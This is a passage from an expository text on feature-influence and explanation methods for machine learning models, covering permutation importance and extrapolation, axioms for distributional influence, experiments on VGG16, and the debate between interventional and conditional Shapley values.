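An influence score therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the quantity, the distribution and the slice, any baseline or replacement values, and whether the score is a sensitivity or a share. An analyst can report all of these choices and still have chosen badly, for example by picking a distribution of interest that contains hardly any real data. Lu and colleagues averaged BERT's derivatives along lines from the vector for a blank to the vectors for actual words, and almost no point on such a line represents a word.

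## What does faithfulness to the data distribution require?

Influence measures should be faithful to the data because training determines a model's behaviour only where there are data. A training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its errors on the training records. Suppose two versions of the moving company's model make the same errors on past applicants, but one gives a 17-year-old with a doctorate 150 points and the other gives 400. Reducing errors doesn't favour either version, so which one the company gets will depend on the type of model and on details such as the random numbers used at the start of training.

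### Permuting features

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, examined how this affects Breiman's permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the records. A later version, with Zhou as third author, has the title *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*. Extrapolation means predicting outside the region that the training data cover. They generated their data from a formula, so they knew how much each feature mattered:

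$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

Every feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The features were all independent in one version of the data, while in the other $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of about 0.9, so hardly any record combined a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$. Hooker and Mentch used 2,000 records to train a linear regression, a neural network with 20 hidden units, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They repeated the procedure 50 times.

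With independent features, all three models ranked the features by the size of their coefficients. With the correlation, the forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, even though all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked them above $x_9$ too, which has a larger one. The linear regression kept the correct order. Hooker and Mentch proved that the expected importance of feature $j$ in a linear regression is

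$$2\hat\beta_j^2 \sum_k (x_{kj} - \bar x_j)^2,$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the fitted coefficient, $x_{kj}$ is the value of the feature in record $k$, and $\bar x_j$ is its average. Correlation with other features doesn't appear in this formula. So shuffling correlated features does not distort the ranking by itself. The model also has to be flexible enough to behave differently away from the data.

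To see where the distortion came from, Hooker and Mentch used a simpler case in which $y$ equals $x_1$ plus noise and $x_2$ has no effect. The two features again had a correlation of 0.9. A decision tree divides the inputs into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training records in each one. No training record has a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, so a rectangle that covers this corner must extend far enough to include some data. In some trees it includes records where both features are high, and in others records where both are low. When shuffling gives a low $x_2$ to a record where both were high, some trees switch to a low prediction, so $x_2$ looks important even though it has no effect on $y$.

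Neural networks went wrong in a different way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind, and predictions varied between networks much more away from the data than near it, so permutation importance partly depends on which network the analyst happened to train. In a variant of the ten-feature experiment with between 100 and 5,000 records, the excess importance disappeared in large samples when the correlation was weak, but some of it remained when the correlation was strong.

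Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature experiment and found the same inflation for the random forest, but not for the neural network. The network explained about 99% of the variance in new records, while the forest explained 85%. The network had probably learned something close to the true formula, which also holds outside the data distribution. Extrapolation therefore doesn't always produce errors, but an analyst with real data has no true formula to check the model against.

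The two groups also disagree about what the right answer is. Hooker and Mentch take the coefficients as the standard, so $x_1$ should be as important as $x_3$ whatever it correlates with. Borgonovo and colleagues draw the new value of $x_1$ from the values that are plausible given the other features. By that standard, the correlation reduces the true importance of $x_1$ from 0.167 to 0.033, because $x_2$ already provides most of the information in $x_1$. Even the linear regression's answer is then far too high. That discrepancy comes from defining importance differently, not from bad extrapolation. The clearest evidence of extrapolation error is the gap between the forest and the linear regression, since both were trained on data from the same formula and evaluated with the same shuffling.

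Borgonovo and colleagues found larger effects in the Boston Housing data, which cover 506 house prices and 13 features. They fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. It was the most accurate of their three models on houses held back for testing, where it explained about 92% of the variance. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, increased the model's mean squared error by about 220. This made the model much less accurate than guessing the average price for every house, which would give an error of about 84, the variance of the prices.

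When Borgonovo and colleagues shuffled ZN in a way that kept its values plausible, its importance fell from 220 to 0.72. The importance of the crime rate fell from 95 to 0.65. Part of each fall occurs because this shuffle measures something different, as in the ten-feature experiment, but individual predictions leave little doubt that the model was also extrapolating. They also computed Shapley values with SHAP for a house worth 8.8 thousand dollars, for which the model predicted 6.0. Property tax received a score of 448, and one of the predictions used to compute that score was about −1,000, or minus one million dollars.

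The random forest was much less affected on these data. One reason may be that a forest predicts averages of training prices, so its predictions cannot fall below the lowest training price, while a regression with products of features has no such limit. Good test accuracy does not rule out this problem, and neither does a model type's success in another experiment.

### Four demands

There are at least four things one could mean by asking an influence measure to respect the data:

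- Run the model only on inputs in the support.
- Let influence depend only on the model's outputs for inputs in the support.
- Let influence depend only on the model's derivatives at inputs in the support.
- Give each region of inputs a weight that matches how common it is.

Running the model only on supported inputs is a procedural rule, and an auditor can check compliance by looking at the inputs the analyst used. QII and permutation importance break this rule whenever they produce an unsupported input, such as a teenage doctor.

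If a measure depends only on a model's outputs in the support, it must assign each feature the same influence in any two models that give the same score to every possible applicant. The correlation between gender and score meets this requirement because it is computed only from the applicants' records and scores. But it is a bad way to find out whether the model uses gender, so a measure can be faithful to the data in this sense and still fail at causality.

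If a measure depends only on the derivatives, two models must get the same influences whenever their outputs respond to small changes at the same rate for every possible applicant. Such a measure can miss large effects. Suppose every applicant lifts either less than 40 kg or more than 60 kg. The model gives 0 points up to 40 kg and 100 points from 60 kg, with a steep rise in between. The derivative is zero for every applicant, as it would be if the model ignored lifting, yet lifting determines the whole score. Hooker and Mentch accepted that derivatives at real data points avoid extrapolation, but pointed out that these derivatives will all be small if the model has a threshold in a region without data.

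Conversely, two models can have the same outputs everywhere on the support but different derivatives there if the support is thin, for instance because two features always move together.

Finally, a measure can use only real applicants and still weight them badly. In the version of the model that gives no credit for lifting beyond 50 kg, suppose we define the influence of lifting as the largest derivative at any applicant. This is 2 points per kilogram for the women, and also for the men as long as at least one man is below the limit. The average derivative is 1.6 for the women but only 0.8 for the men, because most of the men are above the limit.

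The table compares four measures by these demands.

| Measure | Runs the model only on supported inputs | Depends only on outputs there | Depends only on derivatives there | Weights by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of feature and output | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| QII | No | No | No | Partly |
| Largest derivative at any applicant | Yes | Not if the support is thin | Yes | No |
| Average derivative over applicants | Yes | Not if the support is thin | Yes | Yes |

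QII gets "partly" because it draws each new value as often as that value occurs in the pool, but then puts it into a record whose other values may never occur with it, so the whole record can be unrealistic.

The support is also a crude criterion, because it only separates possible inputs from impossible ones, while real training data thin out gradually. An applicant who lifts 150 kg may be possible, but if the company has only ever seen one, the model's score for such people is nearly as arbitrary as its score for teenage doctors. If an analyst describes lifting ability with a normal distribution (a bell curve), every value has some probability, including absurd ones. The support then contains every value, so a rule that excludes inputs outside it excludes nothing. Only the weighting then protects the measure, by making strange inputs count for little, but a huge derivative at a rare input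 can still move the average.

### Three axioms and a theorem

Leino and colleagues derived their measure, distributional influence, from three axioms. Here $\chi_i(f, P)$ denotes the influence of feature $i$ on the quantity of interest $f$ over the distribution of interest $P$, and $f$ must be differentiable.

Linear agreement requires that, if $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, then $\chi_i(f, P) = \alpha_i$. In the simple scoring model, lifting must have an influence of 2, education 10 and gender 0, whichever applicants we average over. This axiom sets the scale and introduces causality, because gender has zero influence however strongly it correlates with lifting. It doesn't encode any of the four demands.

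Distributional marginality encodes the demand that influence depend only on derivatives in the support. Let $X$ be a random input drawn from $P$. If

$$P\left(\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_X = \frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_X\right) = 1,$$

then $\chi_i(f_1, P) = \chi_i(f_2, P)$. In words, if two models respond to feature $i$ at the same rate for every input that $P$ can produce, the feature has the same influence in both, no matter what they do elsewhere.

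The axiom adapts Young's marginality principle from game theory, by which a player's share depends only on what that player contributes. For models, the ordinary principle requires equal influence when two models have the same derivatives at all inputs. The axiom, distributional marginality, is stronger because it also requires equal influence when the derivatives differ only outside the support. Leino and colleagues described it as weaker, but noted elsewhere in the paper that it implies marginality. The extra strength is needed because the ordinary principle would let the teenage doctor affect the influence of age.

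Distribution linearity encodes the demand to weight regions by how common they are. If $P$ is a mixture of distributions $P_a$ with weights $w(a)$, then the influence over $P$ is the same mixture of the separate influences:

$$\chi_i(f, P) = \int w(a)\, \chi_i(f, P_a)\, da.$$

With equal numbers of women and men, an influence of 1.6 for the women and 0.8 for the men must give 1.2 for everyone.

Their first theorem states that only one measure satisfies all three axioms, namely the average partial derivative:

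$$\chi_i(f, P) = \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_x P(x)\, dx.$$

The proof starts with a point mass $P_a$, a distribution that puts all its probability on one input $a$. Suppose the model is $f(x) = 20 + (\text{kilograms}) \times (\text{years of education})/10$ and $a$ is an applicant who lifts 50 kg and has 12 years of education. This applicant scores 80, and the derivative with respect to kilograms lifted is $12/10 = 1.2$.

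Next, take the linear function that has this slope everywhere:

$$\tilde f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_a\right) x_i.$$

In the example, $\tilde f(x) = 1.2 \times (\text{kilograms})$. By linear agreement, the influence of lifting on $\tilde f$ is 1.2. The two functions have the same derivative at $a$, and $P_a$ never produces any other input, so distributional marginality says that lifting must have the same influence on $f$. It doesn't matter that $\tilde f$ gives this applicant 60 points instead of 80, because the axiom concerns only derivatives. Therefore

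$$\chi_i(f, P_a) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_a.$$

Finally, any distribution $P$ is a mixture of point masses, with weight $P(a)$ on input $a$, so distribution linearity requires the influence over $P$ to be the average of the influences at the single inputs, weighted by $P(a)$. This is the formula in the theorem. If half the applicants are like the one above and the other half lift 60 kg and have 16 years of education, the influences at the two inputs are 1.2 and 1.6, and the influence over the distribution is their average, 1.4.

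The average derivative also satisfies the axioms. For a linear function, every derivative equals $\alpha_i$, so the average does too. Two models with the same derivatives throughout the support have the same average derivative, and the average over a mixture is the weighted average of its components' averages.

The proof depends mainly on distributional marginality. For a single input, this axiom makes the measure depend only on the slope at that input, so anyone who wants the measure to detect the steep rise between 40 and 60 kg has to reject the axiom. The requirement of differentiability also excludes many models. A decision tree's output is constant inside each rectangle, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the edges. Distributional influence is therefore not useful for random forests, which gave the clearest extrapolation errors in the ten-feature experiment.

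The axioms also do not guarantee that $P$ is realistic. They hold for any distribution of interest, including one made of invented inputs such as the points on a line from a baseline. Distributional influence is faithful to the distribution the analyst chooses, so it is faithful to the data only if that distribution consists of real or realistic inputs.

### Extending the measure to internal units

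For a unit inside a network, the same idea applies at a slice, where $h$ computes the unit values $z = h(x)$ and $g$ computes the output. The influence of unit $j$ at slice $s$ is

$$\chi_j^s(f, P) = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{h(x)} P(x)\, dx.$$

To estimate it, one runs each input through the first part of the network, takes the derivative of the second part at the resulting unit values, and averages the results. Every derivative is therefore taken at an internal state that an input from $P$ produces. Leino and colleagues proved that averaging over the inputs gives the same result as averaging over the unit values they produce.

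They justified the formula with two more axioms. One, slice invariance, requires that a unit's influence not depend on where the rest of the cut runs. An analyst can cut straight across the unit's layer, or cut so that the unit appears next to the raw inputs. If, for every input, the unit has the same value under both cuts, and setting it to any other value has the same effect on the output, its influence must be the same.

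The preprocessing axiom links internal units to inputs. Suppose the hiring model receives both birth year and age, and birth year always determines age. The company then removes age from the form and has its software compute it from birth year before passing both to the model. Age is now an internal unit, but the model uses it as before. The axiom requires age to keep the influence it had as an input.

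The second theorem claims that only the formula above satisfies slice invariance and preprocessing. To prove it, take any unit $j$ and recut the network so that the cut exposes all the raw inputs together with unit $j$. The second part of the recut network computes the other units for itself:

$$h'(x) = (x, h_j(x)), \qquad g'(x, z_j) = g(h_{-j}(x)\, z_j),$$

where $h_{-j}(x)\, z_j$ means the unit values for input $x$ with the value of unit $j$ replaced by $z_j$. Unit $j$ has the same values and the same effect as in the original cut, so by slice invariance its influence is unchanged. In the recut network, unit $j$ is also something that a preprocessing step computes from the inputs, like age in the hiring example. By the preprocessing axiom, its influence equals that of an ordinary input to $g'$. The first theorem gives the influence of an ordinary input as the average partial derivative,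 which here is the average of $\partial g / \partial z_j$ at the states $h(x)$.

That last step relies on the first theorem, which determines the measure for inputs. Without that result, the second theorem would be false, because a measure that gives zero to every input and every unit satisfies slice invariance and preprocessing, and so does one that doubles every average derivative. These two axioms only extend a measure from the inputs to the internal units, so the full justification needs all five axioms.

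### The experiments on VGG16

In the removal experiment on VGG16, Leino and colleagues switched off units or pixels in order of influence. They used five randomly selected ImageNet classes and the network's first fully connected layer, a late layer of 4,096 units. They ranked the pixels with Integrated Gradients because it had done better than the other pixel methods they considered.

For the units, the class-average ranking worked almost as well as a separate ranking for each photograph. This matters for a measure that satisfies distribution linearity, because an average can hide large differences between photographs. If a unit raised the "pelican" output in half of the pelican photographs and lowered it by a similar amount in the other half, its average influence would be about zero, and the average ranking would be useless for any single photograph. The small difference in performance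 suggests that such cancelling was not a serious problem in this layer.

The output also fell faster when they removed units than when they removed pixels. Leino and colleagues took this as a sign that the influential units represent concepts specific to the class. That may be right, but the comparison is rough, since one per cent of a late layer may well contain more information about the class than one per cent of the pixels.

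In a second test, Leino and colleagues asked whether a small set of influential units is enough to recognise a class. For each of five classes, they measured every unit's average influence on the output for that class. They kept the units with the largest positive and negative influence and set all the others in the layer to zero. The reduced network, which they called an "expert", only has to decide whether a photograph belongs to its class. They built a second set of experts in the same way from the units with the highest average activation, because some earlier researchers had used activation to judge which units matter.

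The table gives the recall of each classifier, which is the share of the photographs in a class that it assigns to that class.

| Class | Original network | Expert from influential units | Expert from active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

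The best experts built from influential units used less than a quarter of the layer, and as little as 1% (about 41 units) could be enough to match the original network. Experts built from active units needed at least half of the layer to match it, and with about 1% they recognised no photographs of their class. A unit can be very active for a photograph of a chainsaw without contributing to the "chainsaw" output, for example because it responds to a background that many classes share.

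Removing most of a layer improves recall, probably because many of the removed units supported the network's other 999 classes. Without those units, the network predicts "chainsaw" more often.

The recall results also call for caution, because recall is easy to raise. A classifier that labelled every photograph "chainsaw" would have a recall of 1. The usual safeguard is precision, the share of photographs labelled "chainsaw" that really show one, and it was 1.0 for every classifier in the table. But Leino and colleagues did not describe the mix of photographs in the test, and high precision is weak evidence if few of the other photographs could be mistaken for a chainsaw. They also tried many sizes of expert and reported the one with the best recall, which makes all the experts look better, though it shouldn't favour influence over activation.

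The comparison with activation is therefore the most convincing part. It supports using derivatives to choose units, but provides little evidence about distributional faithfulness, because neither set of experts was chosen using derivatives at unrealistic inputs. A test of faithfulness would compare experts chosen by averaging the same derivatives over real photographs with experts chosen by averaging them over, say, random noise. The experts themselves are also not faithful in the sense of running a model only on supported inputs, because setting more than three quarters of a layer to zero gives the later layers combinations of unit values that ordinary photographs may never produce.

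## Why can causality and faithfulness to the data conflict?

Causality and faithfulness to the data conflict when features always occur together, because we then cannot tell from real records which of them a model uses. In the earlier applicant pool, every man can lift at least 50 kg and no woman can. Let $x_1$ be 1 for people who can lift that much and 0 for everyone else, and let $x_2$ be 1 for men and 0 for women. Half the applicants have the record $(1,1)$, half have $(0,0)$, and nobody has $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. Model $A = x_1$ hires everyone who can lift at least 50 kg, and model $B = x_2$ hires every man. Both models make the same decision about every applicant, but only $B$ uses gender.

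### The proof

Suppose an influence measure depends only on the model's outputs for inputs in the support, and also has the dummy property, so it assigns zero influence to any feature that the model's function ignores.

1. $A$ and $B$ have the same outputs on the support, so each feature must get the same score in both models.
2. $A$ ignores $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets zero in $A$ and therefore also in $B$.
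3. $B$ ignores $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets zero in $B$ and therefore also in $A$.

Every score is zero, although the output is 1 for half the applicants and 0 for the other half. A measure that always returns zero would have both properties, so the two can both hold. They become inconsistent if we add completeness, because a strong man's scores would then have to add up to 1/2, which is his output of 1 minus the average output of 1/2.

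The argument also holds for non-binary features and complex models. Suppose the other features determine $x_i$ for every real record, as birth year determines age. In any model, we can replace $x_i$ with a formula that computes it from the other features. The new model ignores $x_i$ and gives every real record the same output as before, so $x_i$ must get zero in the original model too. If an application form asks for both age and birth year, both get zero in every model, even one that scores people by age alone.

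A useful measure must therefore drop one of the two properties. Each of the two kinds of Shapley value drops a different one.

### Two value functions

A Shapley value needs a function $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Let $x$ be the record to explain, $X$ a random record from the data, and $\bar S$ the set of absent features. The interventional and conditional value functions are

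$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

For model $A$ and a strong man, both functions give $v(\text{none}) = 1/2$ and $v(1) = v(1,2) = 1$. They differ on $v(2)$, where we know that he is a man but not whether he is strong. The interventional function draws his strength from the whole pool, so $v(2) = 1/2$. The conditional function draws it from the men, who are all strong, so $v(2) = 1$. The score for gender is therefore

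$$\phi_2^{\text{int}} = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0, \qquad \phi_2^{\text{cond}} = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac14.$$

The table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at $(1,1)$ for both models and for a third one that hires people who are both strong and male.

| Model | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $A = x_1$ | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
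| $B = x_2$ | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| "$x_1$ and $x_2$" | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

The interventional values differ across all three models, but computing them requires running the models on weak men and strong women, whom the company has never seen. Computing the conditional values doesn't require such records, but gender then gets a value of a quarter in a model that doesn't use it.

The interventional values in the table take all absent features from one random record. Drawing each absent feature separately gives 3/8 instead of 1/4 for both features of the third model. Half of the resulting records are $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, which lowers the average output from 1/2 to 1/4. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses this model to show that the two ways of drawing are different methods. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated the version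 with separate draws the clearest, even though it produces more impossible records than drawing the features together.

### Correlation of 0.8

With partial correlation, the two values differ by a matter of degree. Let $f = x_1$, and let both features have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.8. At $(1,1)$, both value functions give $v(\text{none}) = 0$ and $v(1) = v(1,2) = 1$. The interventional function gives $v(2) = 0$, because $x_1$ averages 0 in the population. The conditional function gives $v(2) = 0.8$, because $x_1$ averages 0.8 among records with $x_2 = 1$. The interventional scores are $(1, 0)$, and the conditional scores are

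$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.4.$$

For a correlation of $\rho$, the unused feature gets $\rho/2$. With independent features the two methods agree.

The impossibility proof doesn't apply to this example. A normal distribution gives some probability to every region, so two continuous models that agree on the support agree everywhere. Both properties can then hold together, as they do for the average derivative, which is $(1,0)$ here. But the practical conflict remains. To compute $v_{\text{int}}(1)$, the analyst keeps $x_1 = 1$ and draws $x_2$ from the whole population, and about one draw in six is below $-1$. Among real records with $x_1 = 1$, only about one in 740 has such a low $x_2$, so a model that uses both features will have had little training data there.

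*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two values for linear models. The interventional score of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is its coefficient and $\mu_i$ its average. For $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, with averages of zero, the interventional scores are $(1, 2, 3)$. If the last two features have a correlation of 0.8 and the first is independent of them, the conditional scores are $(1, 2.4, 2.6)$. The correlation brings the scores of the last two features closer together, so they no longer equal the coefficients.

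### How derivatives escape the proof

Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are continuous and always equal, for example because the form records each applicant's lifting ability twice. At every real record, the derivatives of $A = x_1$ are $(1,0)$ and those of $B = x_2$ are $(0,1)$. A measure based on derivatives can therefore assign zero influence to the feature each model ignores and still distinguish the two models. The proof does not apply to such a measure because $A$ and $B$ have the same outputs on the support but different derivatives there.

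The price is that the data don't determine the derivatives. Consider

$$f_k(x) = x_1 + k(x_1 - x_2).$$

The bracket is zero whenever $x_1 = x_2$, so every $f_k$ gives every real applicant the same score as $A$. But the derivatives of $f_k$ are $(1+k, -k)$. With $k = 100$ they are $(101, -100)$, which would suggest that the second entry strongly lowers the score. The data determine only the sum of the two derivatives, which is always 1. This sum is the rate at which the score changes when both entries rise together.

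The model fits the training records equally well for every $k$, so the value of $k$ depends on the training method. A method that penalises large squared coefficients would give $k = -1/2$ and split the influence evenly, while other methods may leave $k$ near its random starting value. The derivatives correctly describe the trained model, but a second training run could produce very different ones without changing any applicant's score. The same holds for distributional influence, which averages these derivatives.

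### The case for the interventional value

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined its scores with the conditional value function but computed the interventional one as an approximation, assuming independent features. Janzing and colleagues criticized the theory behind SHAP, arguing that the interventional function was the right quantity to compute. They warned other researchers against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

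They also ran three experiments with linear models, taking $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the true contribution of feature $j$, where $\alpha_j$ is its coefficient. The first used three normally distributed features and the second used ten. For the third, they repeatedly picked four of 561 smartphone measurements of human movement at random and trained a model to predict one from the other three. The interventional values had smaller errors than the conditional values in all three experiments. But this formula also gives the interventional value for a linear model, so the experiments assume what they were meant to test. The experiments do show that the conditional values can be far from the coefficients.

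Sundararajan and Najmi defined the dummy property for the model's function rather than for $v$, so it requires a score of zero for any feature the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how the disease would progress. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional values gave nonzero scores to the other seven too.

Conditional scores can also move in the wrong direction. One of their examples is the model $100x + y$ with three equally common records, $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 while $x$ stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional score of $y$ falls from about 16 to about −8. This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$, so it indicates a high output. The scores correctly reflect how $y$ helps predict the output, but a reader who took them for the effect of $y$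 would get the direction wrong.

Conditional values computed directly from the data can also depend on meaningless details. If no other record shares any of a patient's exact measurements, conditioning on any single feature leaves only that patient's record. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, so every feature gets the same score after averaging over the orders. Sundararajan and Najmi found that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data was enough to cause this. This is an estimation problem, and analysts can reduce it by also counting similar records as matches, though it isn't clear how similar they should be.

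Sundararajan and Najmi preferred the Baseline Shapley value, which takes absent values from one reference record that the analyst chooses. They proved that, under some technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies the dummy property, linearity, symmetry, insensitivity to units, and a monotonicity requirement that rules out the $100x + y$ example. Baseline Shapley does not use the conditional distribution, but it still creates unrealistic inputs. They acknowledged that its mixtures of two photographs are likely to be less realistic than a gradual fade from one to the other.

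### The case for the conditional value

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) replied in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that a model's algebraic form is the wrong thing to explain, because any model has many forms that behave identically on the data. For example, someone can replace gender in a model with a formula in the other inputs, so that the new model makes the same decisions without taking gender as an input. Gender's interventional score then falls to zero, but its conditional score stays the same.

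They tested this by training a neural network on the census income data, then training it further with a penalty whenever changing only the entry for sex changed its output. The further-trained network had the same accuracy as the original and made the same prediction in 98.5% of cases. Its interventional score for sex was zero, while the conditional scores of the two networks were similar.

Frye and colleagues concluded that the two networks have the same gender bias, which is right if bias means unequal results for men and women. But by that definition, $A$ and $B$ are also equally biased, although a company that tests strength may have a legal defence that a company selecting by gender doesn't. The score of zero also correctly describes how the second network treats the sex entry. An auditor worried about unequal results could make the gap between men and women the quantity of interest.

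A different kind of manipulation does more damage to the case for interventional methods. Slack and others, whom both Frye's group and its critics cite, built models that discriminate on real records but follow a harmless rule on the artificial records that SHAP generates. A reassuring score for such a model is misleading about the decisions that real people get.

Frye and colleagues also tested interventional and conditional values on data where they knew the right explanation. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99% of the records, all features were noisy copies of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were copies of the opposite value. A tree-based detector found the outliers with 100% accuracy. An explanation counted as correct if it gave the first five features the five highest scores. A quarter of the interventional explanations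 were wrong when there was very little noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations were wrong much less often at every noise level.

Their own analysis suggests that the errors arose because combining features from a "0" record and a "1" record creates a new outlier, which a working detector should flag. The interventional calculation therefore compared the real outlier with many artificial ones. This is a simpler explanation than the one they gave, which was uncontrolled behaviour away from the data. The experiment shows that replacement values can distort an explanation even when the model handles unusual inputs well.

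Another argument applies to very good models. If $f(x)$ equals the true probability of the outcome given $x$, then $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is the true probability given only the features in $S$, so the scores describe how well each feature predicts the outcome. To check this, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict LSD use from people's use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and computed Shapley values from the accuracies of these forests. These Shapley values agreed with the conditional values of the first forest.

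This property is attractive for studying drug use but a limitation for auditing the forest, because every perfectly accurate model gets the same explanation, whichever inputs it uses.

### Objections to both

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, called the choice a "catch-22". The interventional value requires inputs that can't exist. Suppose an engineer adds a third feature defined as $x_3 = x_1x_2$. For the record $(2, 3, 6)$, computing $v_{\text{int}}(1,2)$ means keeping the 2 and the 3 but replacing the 6 with another value, such as −1, even though their product is still 6.

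The conditional value depends on which features the analyst decides to score. Suppose the company hires people who are strong and have a forklift licence. Half the applicants are strong and half have a licence, independently of each other. For someone with both, the conditional scores of strength and licence are 3/8 each. Now suppose the analyst also scores gender, and all the men and none of the women are strong. The model and its decisions haven't changed, but the licence now gets 5/12, and strength and gender get 1/6 each. Strength and gender together get 1/3, less than the 3/8 that strength got alone. Kumar and colleagues warned that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different results.

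This also explains another complaint by Sundararajan and Najmi, that conditional scores violate linearity. In their example, $y$ gets 22.5 in the model $y^2$ and zero in the model $x$, but 13.25 in the sum of the two models. They scored only $y$ in the first model and only $x$ in the second. If both features are scored in both models, $y$ gets 11.25 and 2, which add up to 13.25. Conditional scores are linear as long as the same features are scored in every model.

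Frye and others had earlier proposed using causal knowledge as a remedy. If strength were known to be a consequence of gender, the calculation could include only the orders in which gender comes first, and strength would then add nothing. Kumar and colleagues objected that the scores would depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about causes.

Some of the objections apply even when features are independent and the two Shapley values agree. Let $f = x_1x_2$, with independent features that average zero. Each feature gets a score of 5 at both $(1, 10)$ and $(10, 1)$. The scores can also mislead people who want to improve their result. For $f = 2 - (x-1)^2$ and a standard normal $x$, someone at $x = 1$ gets a score of 2 for an above-average value. This person might try to raise $x$, but the output is already at its maximum.

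Kumar and colleagues concluded that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general solution and called for methods built around specific uses. They seem right that Shapley values are not a general solution, but the problems with products and with advice come from summarising a complicated function in one number per feature. These problems don't help us choose between intervening and conditioning.

### True to the model or true to the data

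Chen and colleagues argued that the choice between the interventional and conditional values should depend on the purpose. The interventional value is "true to the model", and the conditional value is "true to the data". They gave one example of each.

One experiment trained a logistic regression to predict default from the loan records of LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. It ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This had to happen, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the inputs, so setting feature $i$ to its average lowers them by exactly its interventional score, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. The experiment shows only which features matter to the model, not what an applicant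 should do.

One experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. A drug response was simulated as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. A Lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only some of a group of correlated features, was then trained on the data. Ranking genes by conditional value found more of the 40 true genes than ranking by interventional value. When the Lasso drops a true gene in favour of a correlated one, the true gene's interventional value is zero, but its conditional value still gives it some credit.

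Conditional values also credit correlated genes that have no effect, so they can help shortlist genes for laboratory tests but can't establish causes. Interventional values worked about as well when the model was an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. In the earlier example, fitting an Elastic Net gives a $k$ that divides the influence between the features, so the explanation method doesn't have to divide it.

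A third experiment used health survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero. Its conditional value was not zero, and including it reduced the scores of the other features. Chen and colleagues suggested using conditional values to detect models that depend on an excluded sensitive feature through its correlates. They acknowledged that a simple correlation analysis could do the same.

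The compromise is persuasive because the two values serve different purposes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the interventional value for debugging and the conditional one for predictive importance. But knowing the purpose doesn't make either value reliable. A bank that wants to explain its model still gets scores that depend on unrealistic records, and a biologist still has to estimate how the features vary together, which is difficult with many features.

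Researchers still disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional Shapley values. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), researchers first treated interventional values as an easy approximation of conditional ones, but some came to prefer them because a feature the model doesn't use gets a value of zero. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent versions of widely used SHAP tools compute the interventional value by default, but considers the conditional value more relevant to which features carry information about a prediction. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, calls interventional values misleading when features depend strongly on one another.

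### Two conditions for time series

Features in a time series are nearly always correlated, because today's value resembles yesterday's. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proposes two conditions for scores that describe how a forecasting model uses past values:

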